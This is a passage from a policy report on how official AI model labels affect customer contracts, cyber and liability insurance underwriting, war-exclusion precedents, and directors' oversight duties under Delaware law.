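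A clear clause would name government restrictions and give the customer a right to move to another model or end the contract. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check their promises to customers and any rules that apply to their sector before rerouting work to a different model, because the replacement may need its own approval.

### Bargaining over a label and waiting out an order

Customers could negotiate over the label because Anthropic wanted their business and OpenAI was making a better offer. They had no such leverage over the Commerce Department. Only Anthropic could satisfy the government's concern, so its customers had to wait. Organisations that the government had approved were the first to get a model back.

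The practical difference was smaller for some regulated companies. A bank that couldn't accept 30-day retention couldn't use Fable 5 for 12 weeks, from 9 June until Anthropic announced the temporary exception on 1 September. The shutdown covered less than three of those weeks. The private label only changed the terms, but it kept the bank from using the model for longer than the government order that ended the service. The bank could use older Claude models throughout.

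### Official labels in API terms

Anthropic's commercial and service-specific terms refer to Covered Models but don't mention the EU's systemic-risk class or the US "covered frontier model" label. There is no documented case of another provider's API terms naming an official label.

People do confuse the labels. On Anthropic's page about EFS, the payments company Stripe says the system will let it use "covered frontier models" while keeping its logs in its own cloud. The US executive order uses that term, but the context makes clear that Stripe means the models on Anthropic's list. If the same mistake appeared in a contract, the parties could end up arguing over a classified government decision when they had meant to refer to a public web page.

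An official label could still affect customers under the existing wording. If the European Commission restricted a systemic-risk model, the clause on services prohibited by law would let Anthropic suspend it. The clause also allows suspension if providing the service "would result in a material increase in the cost", so a label that brought expensive new duties might be enough even if no authority had restricted the model. Anthropic hasn't publicly used the clause in this way, and a customer could dispute whether the increase was material.

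## AI exclusions and cyber insurance underwriting

There is no documented case of an insurer using an official model label to decide whom to cover or what to charge. Insurers have begun to address AI in their policies, but the new exclusions depend on whether AI contributed to a loss, so they treat a small text-summarising model the same as one in the EU's systemic-risk class. The Lloyd's of London insurance market has already tried letting a government's statement help decide claims under its cyberwar exclusions, but it soon gave that statement less weight.

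### From application to policy

A cyber policy typically covers the cost of dealing with a break-in or data leak, claims from people whose data leaked, and income lost while systems are down. To get one, a company fills in an application, usually with a broker's help. US insurer At-Bay's *Cyber Insurance Application* (2026) has 31 questions, none of them about AI. The questions cover topics including how many people's sensitive data the company holds, how staff log in, whether it keeps offline backups and whether it has had recent losses. Applicants also tick which remote-access and security software they use, from lists of more than a dozen brands.

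The underwriter turns the answers into a score and a price. AIG's *Cyber Underwriting Application* uses a gold star to mark the optional questions that strongly affect the score. An applicant can skip them and still get a quote, but AIG may then make its own assumptions about the missing answers.

In a simplified pricing method, the underwriter multiplies a base premium by a factor for each feature of the applicant. For the firm that sells note-writing software to hospitals, the underwriter might multiply a base premium of $10,000 by 1.2 for holding health data and by 0.9 for good login security, which gives $10,800. Another factor of 1.15 for using a systemic-risk model would raise the premium to $12,420.

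Underwriters can also change what the policy covers. In *Your client's staff are pasting data into ChatGPT*, Sellers quotes Daniel Winn, a London broker, as saying that some insurers cover AI losses up to the policy's full limit, while one or two cap them at around £250,000. On a £2 million policy, that cap would reduce the cover for AI losses to about an eighth of the full limit. An insurer could apply such a cap, or an exclusion, only to labelled models.

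Insurers currently know little about their customers' AI. The Lloyd's Market Association (LMA), which represents insurers in the Lloyd's market, surveyed its members in 2025 and received 144 responses, nearly all from underwriters. Many found the questions hard to answer because insurers collect little data on AI use when they write a policy. The LMA's review of its model cyber clauses treats AI as a kind of software, so a frontier model falls within the clauses' definition of a "computer system", just as a spreadsheet program does.

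Applicants still have a duty to disclose when insurers don't ask. Selorm Kofi Domeh, another broker on the panel Sellers describes, said insurers have no consistent set of questions about AI, so brokers have to volunteer whatever they think is important. A cautious broker might therefore mention the label even if the application form doesn't mention it.

### The 2026 exclusions

General liability insurance covers a business that injures someone, damages their property or harms them in ways such as libel. Many US insurers build these policies from standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a guide for insurance agents, describes three optional exclusions for generative AI that ISO introduced in January 2026. CG 40 47, the broadest, removes cover for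 bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", the category that includes libel. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from a separate policy on finished products and completed work.

All three use the same definition. CG 40 48, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), defines generative AI as "a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses. The definition has no compute threshold, capability test or reference to any official list, so a model trained with 10^21 FLOP fits it as well as one trained with 10^26. Once an insurer has shown that an injury arose out of generative AI, it has no reason under this wording to find out which model was involved.

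Some insurers have gone further. Big I quotes an "absolute" exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley that applies to the use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity", so it can affect a policyholder who never used AI. Haynes Boone, a law firm that advises policyholders, found an exclusion in an actual policy that is limited to the policyholder's own use of generative AI but reaches any claim "in any way involving" that use. Other exclusions name ChatGPT or Midjourney, according to ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands*. These are only examples of generative AI, so the same exclusion would also apply to a lesser-known tool.

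Insurers have struggled to define AI. The Insurer's *AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers' exclusions* (2025) found that Cincinnati Financial had taken an international definition of all AI and added a phrase that seemed to limit it to generative AI. Frederick Mutual had defined AI, in effect, as anything that uses AI. An official class with a published list of models would spare insurers from writing their own definitions, at least for the models on the list.

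It is unclear how many policies now contain the exclusions. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*, a broker's note, reports that CG 40 47 is beginning to appear in policies. George Lewin-Smith predicted that 95 percent of insurers would adopt the ISO forms immediately, but he co-founded Testudo, which sells cover for the losses those forms exclude. Other insurers are adding AI cover instead. In June 2026, CFC, a specialist insurer, announced that it was adding explicit AI cover to seven of its policies because customers had asked for it (CFC, 2026).

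### Which AI losses insurers will cover

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026), the most systematic survey of this market, compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, for a total of 1,430 pairs. Three people independently coded each pair as expressly covered, unclear, excluded, or without any public position, and settled disagreements by discussion.

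Most pairs had no public position. Of the 461 that did, the coders marked 243 as covered, 127 as unclear and 91 as excluded. The figure of 243 is an upper limit, as the paper notes, because the coders accepted marketing language. If an insurer's web page mentioned "hallucination" (a model's false statements), they counted hallucination as covered, even though the contract might exclude most such claims. They also read the ISO exclusion narrowly and applied it to only 3 threats, compared with 39 for Berkley's absolute exclusion.

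Leung and colleagues sort the threats into four tiers:

- **Covered:** several products expressly cover the threat. Hallucination, copyright infringement and "model drift", the decline in a model's accuracy as the world changes, are in this tier.
- **Silent:** older policies neither include nor exclude the threat, so a claim depends on how the parties read the wording. An example is employees using AI tools that their company hasn't approved.
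- **Excluded:** particular insurers have chosen to refuse the threat, although others may cover it.
- **Outside ordinary insurance:** the threat doesn't meet the usual conditions for insurance. False claims about a company's own AI are here because they are usually deliberate. So is the dependence of many companies on one model.

Cover doesn't match the losses that occur. A companion paper compared the threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents. Seven products expressly covered model drift, which caused none of the incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Insurers may be selling cover for what they can define and measure, and an official threshold is attractive for the same reason.

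### Many customers, one model

An insurer can usually pay its claims because its customers' losses are mostly unrelated. If 1,000 policyholders each have a 1 percent chance per year of a $100,000 AI loss, the insurer expects 10 claims a year, or $1 million. If the losses are independent, it will rarely see more than 20 claims in a year. But if all 1,000 policyholders rely on one model, with a 1 percent chance per year that it fails for everyone, the expected cost is still $1 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $100 million in a year when the model fails.

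Leung and colleagues consider this build-up of claims across an insurer's customers the only new insurance problem among the 55 threats, and none of the products they examined covers it. Their examples of a shared failure include a faulty update, a security hole and "a regulatory action that pulls a model from market", which happened to Fable 5 a month after the paper's first version. They predict that insurers will respond by capping total losses from one AI provider or excluding losses caused by a provider's failure.

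A label would be a poor tool for this. If 600 of the 1,000 policyholders use systemic-risk models, they might all use the same one or be spread across six. The insurer needs the names of the models and their providers, and it could ask for them directly, as At-Bay does for security software.

### Restricted models and the price of uncertainty

Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, has come closest to arguing that a model's status, in this case restricted access, affects premiums. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an earlier Mythos model only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. In *Anthropic’s Fourth Way*, a June report for Gallagher Re, Pocock calls this a new category of distribution, alongside open-source, open-weight and proprietary models.

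*Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods* (Mixides, 2026) quotes Pocock's argument that "if a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced". For example, an insurer that expects a customer to cost $5,000 a year might charge $6,000 if it trusts the estimate and $8,000 if it doesn't. The extra $2,000 covers the insurer's uncertainty, and the customer would pay it even if the model were safer than its rivals.

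Underwriters want to know how often a model fails in use and whether it would fail at many companies at once. Public test scores don't show this. According to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026), Gallagher Re objects that the tests measure performance under controlled conditions and that developers increasingly train models on the test material. Scores also bunch near the top, so they barely distinguish one model from another. The EU's compute threshold and the NSA's hacking tests wouldn't measure these risks either.

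One weakness in the argument is that few policyholders could use the restricted model, so its mistakes would cause few of their claims. The model matters to insurers mainly because attackers might get it, and an attacker who did would threaten every policyholder, whichever model that policyholder used. Restriction may not slow attackers much, since Gallagher Re itself notes that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 performed comparably in the UK AI Security Institute's tests.

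Outsiders could also test a version of the newest Mythos model with its safeguards on, because Anthropic released it as Fable 5 the day before the trade press reported Pocock's warning. But the ARC Prize Foundation refused to test Fable 5 because of data retention, so a private label did reduce the independent evidence available to insurers, much as Pocock feared. No insurer has publicly attributed a higher premium to it.

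### Does any insurer use an official label?

Public application forms and policy wordings contain no example of an insurer, broker or reinsurer using the EU's systemic-risk class or the US covered frontier model label. This evidence is thin because insurers publish few of their forms and almost none of the terms they negotiate with individual customers. Underwriters can also ask about a label in a private email.

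Even insurance applications that include questions about AI leave out the label. One from Philadelphia Indemnity has two such questions, according to Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications*, an article by lawyers at the firm Hunton. The first is about the share of revenue from AI software or services, and the second is about whether the business uses generative AI to produce original content. The *AI Software Insurance Underwriting Application*, an online form that doesn't identify the insurer, comes closer because applicants must state whether they develop their own models, fine-tune other people's or rely on models hosted by someone else. They still don't have to give any model's official class.

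Insurers do have reasons to start asking about the EU class. At-Bay's lists of security products show that a cyber insurer will collect brand names when it finds them useful, and a question about the class would add just one checkbox. Brokers are also paying attention to regulation. Gallagher's *The EU AI Act through a Cyber Risk Transfer Lens* (2025) warns UK businesses that the Act can apply to them if people in the EU use their AI's output.

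Insurers currently have stronger reasons not to use the label than to use it. The respondents to the LMA's survey were most concerned about AI giving bad professional advice, which a model of any class can do. An insurer that wants to avoid AI losses can already exclude all generative AI with an ISO form, without investigating each customer's software. An insurer that excluded only labelled models could lose customers to competitors such as CFC. Many policyholders also couldn't say whether they use a labelled model. A dentist who buys scheduling software rarely knows which model it runs on, and nobody outside the government can check the NSA's threshold.

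Insurers therefore seem more likely to add a question to their applications than an exclusion to their policies, and more likely to refer to the EU class than the US label. Insurers of software companies would probably ask first, since their customers know which models they chose. Private audits are more likely than a model label to affect cover. According to Leung and colleagues, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company already ties its liability insurance of up to $50 million to an audit called AIUC-1. An audit of how a company uses AI gives an underwriter information about that customer, whereas a model label is the same for every company that uses the model.

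### When a government's statement decides a claim

Cyber-war exclusions are the closest precedent for an official label in an insurance policy. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which several governments blamed on Russia, spread worldwide and caused heavy losses at the drug company Merck. Merck's insurers relied on old war exclusions and lost because these "applied only to traditional forms of warfare", according to the ruling quoted by JD Supra. Insurers needed new wording that included a way to decide whether a state was behind an attack.

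In November 2021 the Lloyd's Market Association published four model clauses. One of them, *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, relies mainly on the government of the country where the affected computers are located to determine whether a state was responsible for an attack. If that government attributes the attack to another state, its statement is the "primary but not exclusive" evidence. While the parties wait for a statement, the insurer may rely on a reasonable inference that a state was responsible, and it pays nothing during this period. If the government takes unreasonably long, stays silent or declares itself unable to decide, the insurer has to prove attribution with other evidence.

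Lawyers quickly found problems with relying on governments to attribute attacks. Mallesons' *Lloyd's of London announces cyber attack insurance exclusions* points out that governments very rarely do so in public. A policyholder could therefore wait for a statement that never comes. Bradley's *Four New Cyber War Exclusions from Lloyd’s Market Association* (2022) adds that the government responsible for attribution might itself have carried out the attack. Even an honest government could name a culprit or keep quiet for diplomatic reasons unrelated to the insurance claim.

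The Lloyd's Market Association revised its exclusion within 14 months. Under the January 2023 version, *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, both sides consider whatever reasonable evidence they have, which "may include" a government's attribution. This version also drops the rule that the insurer pays nothing while attribution is pending.

Insurers continued to disagree about how strict the exclusions should be. Some Lloyd's insurers complained that the market's 2022 rules put them at a disadvantage against competitors elsewhere, according to DAC Beachcroft's *State-backed cyber-attack exclusions* (2024). Many policies outside Lloyd's still use wording close to a clause from before the Second World War, as Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* notes. Two companies hit by the same attack could therefore get different decisions on their claims.

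An exclusion based on the EU's systemic-risk class would avoid some of these problems. The class exists before the loss, and if the Commission publishes its list, both sides can check it against the date of the incident. An exclusion based on the US label would work worse than one based on attribution. An insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, and the proof would be classified, so the policyholder would usually win. Official statuses can also change while a claim is pending, as one of Anthropic's two supply-chain-risk designations did.

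Some brokers expect AI exclusions to develop as war exclusions did. In *Cyber insurers reassess AI exposure as Mythos shifts focus to policy coverage* (Garlick, 2026), George Grimshaw of Clear Group said that insurers might exclude AI-enabled attacks and that Lloyd's might require this across its market. Tom Dryden of McGill and Partners thought the talk about AI was overstated, and expected more attackers rather than a new kind of attack. If Grimshaw is right, insurers will again face an attribution problem. They would have to show that an attacker used AI and, if the exclusion covered only labelled models, which model it was, even though attackers have every reason to hide the traces.

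### One error, three policies

Suppose the hospital firm's software copies parts of some patients' records into other patients' notes. A doctor relies on one of these notes and prescribes the wrong dose. The injured patient claims $400,000 from the firm. The hospital claims $150,000 for notifying the patients whose details were disclosed and $250,000 for checking and correcting thousands of notes.

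The firm has three policies. An injury claim would normally go to its general liability policy, but the insurer has added CG 40 47, so that policy pays nothing. The cyber policy covers accidental disclosure of health data, with a $100,000 sublimit for losses involving AI. The professional policy, which technology companies often call "errors and omissions" cover, pays for a client's financial losses from faulty software. It has no AI exclusion, but it doesn't cover bodily injury. Ignoring deductibles, the firm recovers $350,000 of the $800,000.

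If the firm had used a systemic-risk model, it would have recovered the same amount, because none of these terms refers to a model's class. The last column of the table adds a hypothetical exclusion for systemic-risk models to the professional policy.

| | Claimed | Paid: unlabelled model | Paid: labelled model, same wording | Paid: labelled model, invented exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General liability (injury) | $400,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
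| Cyber (disclosure) | $150,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Professional (correcting notes) | $250,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 | $0 |
| Total | $800,000 | $350,000 | $350,000 | $100,000 |
| Left for the firm | | $450,000 | $450,000 | $700,000 |

A label can reduce insurance only where a policy still covers some AI risk. The hypothetical exclusion costs the firm $250,000, but it would have cost nothing in the general liability policy, because CG 40 47 had already removed the cover.

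How a claim is described can matter just as much. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, explains that cover usually depends on the legal nature of the claim rather than the technology behind it. Even if no one mentioned a label, the professional insurer might send the whole $400,000 to the cyber policy if the hospital treated the cost of correcting its notes as part of the privacy breach. The cyber policy would still pay only $100,000, leaving the insured firm $250,000 worse off.

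### Income lost to a government order

Business-interruption cover pays for income a company loses when it can't operate normally. Dependent business-interruption cover applies when the problem is at a supplier. In a guide for brokers, Chubb suggests that clients check whether they have either kind of cover in case an AI vendor fails. Whether they are covered depends on which events the policy counts as a failure.

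Suppose a company with such a policy lost $3,000 a day during the 19-day shutdown of Fable 5 in June, and the policy had a one-day waiting period. If the policy covered any unplanned interruption at a supplier, the company could claim 18 × $3,000 = $54,000. If it required a cyberattack or a technical malfunction, the company would get nothing, since Anthropic turned off a working model on purpose. No insurance claim over the shutdown has been publicly reported.

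An insurer might also invoke the war exclusion. The LMA's 2021 clause defines war to include "confiscation or nationalisation or requisition" of property under a government's order. The June order didn't take the models away from Anthropic, so an argument that it falls under this definition would be weak, but the clause applies "whether war be declared or not" and a policyholder might have to go to court to defeat the argument. The 2023 version removes the argument by limiting war to armed conflict.

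Insurers have good reason to be wary of this risk, because one order can cause claims from thousands of customers on the same day. Leung and colleagues discuss bonds that would pass such losses to investors and pay out after a defined event, such as a provider's outage or the suspension of a model. The market has no agreed definition of the triggering event, and the payout might not match what each company lost.

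A label would be most relevant to an underwriter covering government-ordered shutdowns. The European Commission has an additional ground for restricting systemic-risk models, so the underwriter would have some reason to ask whether a model is in that class. The underwriter would also need to consider other powers, such as export controls.

### A wrong answer about a model

At-Bay's form allows the insurer to rescind the policy over any misrepresentation or omission in the application. Rescission cancels the policy from the start, so the insurer normally returns the premium and pays no claims, even for a ransomware attack that had nothing to do with AI. Many US states allow rescission only if the misstatement was material, meaning it mattered to the insurer's decision. An insurer that asked about a label but never used the answer in pricing would struggle to show that a wrong answer was material.

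Timing also matters. Say an insurer asks whether the hospital firm uses a systemic-risk model, and the firm answers "no" on 1 March for a policy that starts on 1 April. If the firm had switched to such a model in February without telling the employee who filled in the form, the answer was false when the firm gave it. If the Commission instead designates the firm's model on 20 March, the answer was true at signing, but At-Bay's terms would require the firm to report the change because the policy hasn't started. A designation in June wouldn't make the application false, though a separate condition in the policy might still require the firm to report it.

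A question about the US label would be harder to answer safely. The person who signs At-Bay's form declares that the answers are true to the best of their knowledge "after reasonable inquiry", which should protect a firm that asked its supplier and got an honest "we don't know". But the form's separate rescission notice refers to "any misrepresentation" without that qualification, so the insurer and the firm could each cite part of the form in their favor. The Law360 article recommends stating what a supplier wouldn't disclose and dating each answer. For example, the firm could write that, as of 1 March, its supplier had not told it of any designation.

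British law is less harsh on an honest mistake. Beazley's *Cyber Insurance Application*, an older UK form, reflects a rule that an applicant can meet its duty of disclosure by giving a prudent insurer enough information to know that it should ask more. Under the Insurance Act 2015, an insurer can cancel the policy and keep the premium if a misstatement was deliberate or reckless. If the misstatement was neither, an insurer that would have charged more for the same terms can reduce the claim payment in proportion. A firm that paid £10,000 for a policy that should have cost £12,500 would receive 80 percent of its claim, so the wrong answer would cost it £70,000 on a £350,000 loss.

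## What a label changes for boards of directors

The EU's systemic-risk label creates work for the board of the company that makes a model. It gives no new duty to the board of a company that uses the model, but it might make those directors easier to sue if the model causes harm. The effect on lawsuits is still a theory. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis wrote in May 2026 that no Delaware court had ruled on a claim that directors failed to oversee AI risk (*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*).

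### The maker's board and Commitment 8

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets out the board's work in Commitment 8 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The chapter applies only to companies with a model in the systemic-risk class. A company that signs it must decide who is responsible for systemic risk, give those people enough resources and promote "a healthy risk culture". There are four responsibilities:

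| Responsibility | The job | Who does it in the Code's suggested arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A board committee, such as the risk or audit committee, or an independent council |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to serious incidents | Executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research |
| Support and monitoring | Help with the risk work, check it and carry out risk assessments | An executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or products |
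| Assurance | Tell the supervising body whether all this is adequate | Someone like the head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate |

Under the Code, a company that follows this arrangement is presumed to have met the first part of Commitment 8, but companies may use other arrangements. A small company can assign oversight mainly to one board member.

The Code requires a company to have its safety framework "confirmed", which means approved under the company's own governance rules. The framework is the document that describes how the company manages systemic risk. The Code doesn't expressly require a board vote, so the company's rules might leave the decision to the chief executive. The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. A company that notifies the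 Commission on 1 March and plans to launch on 5 April must therefore approve its framework by 22 March, a week before the four weeks end.

The Code requires a company's management bodies to oversee how the company allocates staff, money, information and computing power to the people with the four responsibilities. It sets no minimum budget, but a board that approves a safety team and never asks whether the team gets enough computing time for its tests would have trouble showing that it had met this requirement.

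The board or an independent body must also receive assurance that the process is adequate. The Code sets no fixed schedule for this in large companies, so two signatories could reasonably disagree about whether one report a year is enough.

In October 2026, more than a year after the Code appeared, the European Commission published a report on how to interpret Commitment 8. The report concentrates on how to divide the four responsibilities, because it identifies this as the part that most needs clarifying. It compares the Code with good practice in other safety-critical industries and gives companies a checklist.

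One difficulty is deciding how much power an independent council needs to take the board's place. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a role in the company's governance, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the share-sale filing that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Whether or not Anthropic gives the trust the oversight job, a council in that position could fit the Code's wording and still be unable to stop a launch. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) proposes criteria for grading companies' safety frameworks, including a clear description of such a body's role. That description would help readers spot the problem but wouldn't give the council more power.

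Signing the Code also gives a board less legal protection than it might expect. A company can rely on the Code to help demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that this doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance. Only harmonised standards, which the EU publishes in its Official Journal, create that presumption.

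### The duty of oversight in Delaware

Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts largely decide when shareholders can sue directors for poor supervision. These suits are usually derivative, meaning shareholders sue on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company.

A claim that directors failed to oversee their company is called a Caremark claim, after a 1996 case about a healthcare company. The court required directors to try in good faith to make sure that important information reaches them. Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors breach this duty if they completely fail to set up any system of reporting or controls, or if they have a system but consciously fail to monitor it, for example by ignoring its warnings.

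Both require bad faith, so carelessness isn't enough. In *Stone*, the bank had paid $50 million in fines, but the shareholders still lost because its board had put a compliance programme in place. The court in *Caremark* called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win, and the Delaware Supreme Court repeated that description in *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019.

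*Marchand* is the best-known exception. Blue Bell made almost only ice cream, and three people died after listeria got into its products. Using the company's own records, a shareholder alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no rule requiring managers to report on food safety and no regular discussion of it. Managers had received worrying reports, but the minutes didn't show that the board heard about them. The court let the claim go ahead.

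The Delaware Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). According to the complaint, no board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety, and the directors treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. The court found the claims of both kinds of breach plausible enough to proceed. The case settled for $237.5 million, JD Supra reports.

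Even in the famous successes, the courts ruled only that the case could continue and did not find the directors liable. Trials are rare. Yehonatan Shiman, writing on a Columbia Law School blog, describes an $8 billion suit against Meta's directors and officers, which reached trial in July 2025, as perhaps the first Caremark claim involving a public company's director to do so.

A second Boeing case, decided on 13 August 2026, shows how much a working system protects a board. After the crashes, the directors had created an aerospace safety committee, according to the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026). In January 2024 a door plug blew out of a Boeing jet at about 15,000 feet because workers hadn't put its bolts back. Shareholders sued again, and 95 pages of their complaint described reports that the board had received over three years. The court took these reports as evidence that the directors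 were doing their job and dismissed the case (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026, *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*). Some of the supposed warnings had nothing to do with the door plug, and the board had agreed to slow production for the sake of quality.

### Does a label make directors easier to sue?

Suppose the firm that sells note-writing software to hospitals is a Delaware company and switches to a systemic-risk model. The software puts wrong drug doses into notes, patients are hurt, and the hospitals leave. Shareholders sue the directors, arguing that the label should have alerted them. To win, the shareholders would need four things to be true.

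Directors who saw their model on an official list can't easily claim they had never heard of the risk. But a warning counts in Caremark cases only if it clearly signals illegality or coming damage to the company, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026). The systemic-risk label mostly signals a large training run. It's also quite possible that nobody told the board about the label. In the US, designation as a covered frontier model might give no notice at all because it can be secret.

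**The risk was central to the business.** Food safety was central to Blue Bell, and accurate notes are central to this firm. Centrality depends on what the company does with the model, so accurate notes would be just as central if the firm used a small model with no label. A supermarket chain that uses a model with the systemic-risk label to write its newsletter takes on hardly any risk that matters to its survival.

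The label doesn't prove that the board had no oversight system or that it ignored a warning. It might even help the directors if it prompts them to ask for a report on the model and the minutes record the discussion. The directors are at risk if they receive a clear report showing both the label and the model's dosing errors, and knowingly do nothing. Even then, the dosing errors are much stronger evidence than the label.

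**Harm followed** here, but Debevoise adds that the warning must relate closely to the harm. The EU's classification wasn't meant to predict wrong doses, so it relates only loosely to this harm. A disaster also doesn't prove bad faith. *Marchand* cites an earlier case in which General Motors' directors escaped liability even though defects had killed customers.

A label might make little difference to whether a shareholder claim succeeds, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose shareholders have a 20 percent chance of proving notice without the label. If they prove it, they have a 50 percent chance of proving that the risk was central, then a 10 percent chance of proving bad faith, then a 30 percent chance of proving a close enough link to the harm. Their overall chance of success is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003, or 0.3 percent. If the label raises the chance of proving notice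 to 60 percent and changes nothing else, the overall chance triples to 0.9 percent, and the claim would still almost certainly fail.

Other labels fit the four premises better. A customer can learn from Anthropic's Covered Model list that Anthropic will store the customer's data by default. If the firm's directors knew this, knew that the firm had promised hospitals the opposite, and let the switch go ahead anyway, the warning would match the harm exactly.

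The supply-chain-risk designation is the most dangerous label to ignore, because it can make using a product a breach of a federal contract. Under the 2026 Boeing decision, directors may weigh business risks as they see fit but have no discretion to disobey clear legal obligations. Directors of a defence contractor who knowingly let the company use Claude on a contract that prohibits it would struggle to defend that as a business judgment.

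The same distinction makes the EU label more serious for the model's maker than for its customers. Once a model is in the class, its maker has a legal duty to test and secure it. A Delaware court would presumably judge harshly any directors who deliberately let their company skip this work. Several signatories of the Code, including Anthropic, have Delaware boards, so Commitment 8 could be used as evidence in a Delaware court. A risk committee and regular assurance reports are very close to what Blue Bell's board lacked.

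### "It wasn't on the list"

Directors would have a weak defense if they argued that they had no reason to worry about a model because it had no label. Blue Bell's directors pointed out that the company had to meet food-safety rules, that inspectors visited its plants and that it commissioned audits from time to time. The court rejected that argument because nominal compliance by managers didn't show that the board had any oversight system of its own. The lack of a label is even weaker support, since it may mean that nobody inspected the model.

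The absence of a label could help directors accused of ignoring a warning, because a label would have been one possible warning, but it wouldn't help directors accused of having no system for monitoring risk.

The case is harder if a board makes the label part of its oversight system. Suppose the directors tell managers to send them a report on every systemic-risk model the company uses and to handle all other models themselves. The rule is crude, but Delaware courts give boards wide discretion in designing their systems, and a plaintiff won't win by arguing that the system should have been better. The rule would probably protect the directors if the company used AI only for minor tasks. It probably wouldn't protect the hospital firm's directors if the firm's whole business ran on an unlabelled model and the rule kept them from ever hearing about wrong doses.

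### Filings, lawsuits and advice

The closest thing to a documented effect is in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October so that the company could sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the risk factors, which tell investors what could go wrong, include the Pentagon, presumably because of the supply-chain-risk designation. But that label applies to a supplier, not a model, so the filing is weak evidence that companies will treat a model's capability class as something investors need to know.

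Shareholders have started suing over AI. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* describes a derivative suit, filed in a California federal court, whose language comes close to a Caremark claim. The reported allegations don't involve a model label. The alleged warnings are lawsuits over copyright and biometric data, which illustrate that shareholders see a red flag in signs that the company is breaking the law and will have to pay for it.

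In August 2026 a federal judge in New York let part of an investor suit against the pharmacy company CVS proceed on the theory that CVS had told "actionable half-truths" about the effects of its AI use, according to Law360's *CVS Must Face Investor Claims Over AI Use Omissions*. Suits over what a company told investors could matter more for labels than Caremark does. A company might face a similar accusation if it warned investors that a key supplier "could" receive a designation when the supplier already had one, and the shareholders wouldn't have to prove that the board had no oversight system. But investors who sued Boeing over its disclosures about the door plug lost their class certification on appeal because they had no solid way to calculate damages, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors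 and Officers* recounts.

Law firms have written far more about board oversight of AI than courts have. Law360's *Operational AI Washing*, an article by lawyers at Akerman, argues that older cases give boards a blueprint for AI. This is a prediction about what judges will do, but it may be right. Caremark oversight claims do sometimes survive, and in September 2025 a Delaware court refused to dismiss one about the drug company Teligent (Bonadurer, 2026, *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case*).

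The advice about labels is also mostly addressed to the company. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advise developers to assess their models' hacking abilities, leave time in their release schedules for government access and consider security clearances for staff. They don't claim that the "covered frontier model" label changes what directors owe shareholders.

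A board could follow such advice by writing it into a committee's charter, the document that sets out the committee's job. "Review any change in the regulatory status of our main AI models" would be enough. Boeing's safety committee shows that a change like this can protect directors years later, although Boeing's board acted after two crashes, which are a stronger reason to act than an entry on a list.

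### Who pays if the directors lose

Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance covers claims against a company's leaders personally. It matters a great deal in oversight cases because it can cover damages and settlements that directors might otherwise have to pay themselves under Delaware law. A company's charter can protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith. The company can cover their legal costs in a derivative suit, but it generally can't reimburse a settlement, because the money would go from the company to the directors and back again.

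Suppose the hospital firm's directors settle for $10 million. Under an ordinary directors and officers (D&O) policy with a high enough limit, the insurer might pay all of it. If the policy had an AI exclusion as broad as the "absolute" one W. R. Berkley wrote, the insurer could refuse, whether or not the model had a label, and the directors might have to pay the settlement themselves.

A D&O insurer could ask about labels in its application. This would make sense for a company like Anthropic, because its models' status determines some of its legal duties. For most other companies, an underwriter would learn more by asking what the board hears about AI and how often, which a Delaware judge would also want to know.

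## Cliff effects and incentives to stay below a threshold

A developer can anticipate crossing a compute threshold before training starts. If crossing it would be burdensome enough, the developer has a reason to build a smaller model than it wanted. Economists have measured this kind of avoidance among French employers. There is no documented case of an AI developer doing it, though public data on training compute are too sparse to rule it out.

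### When the smaller model earns more

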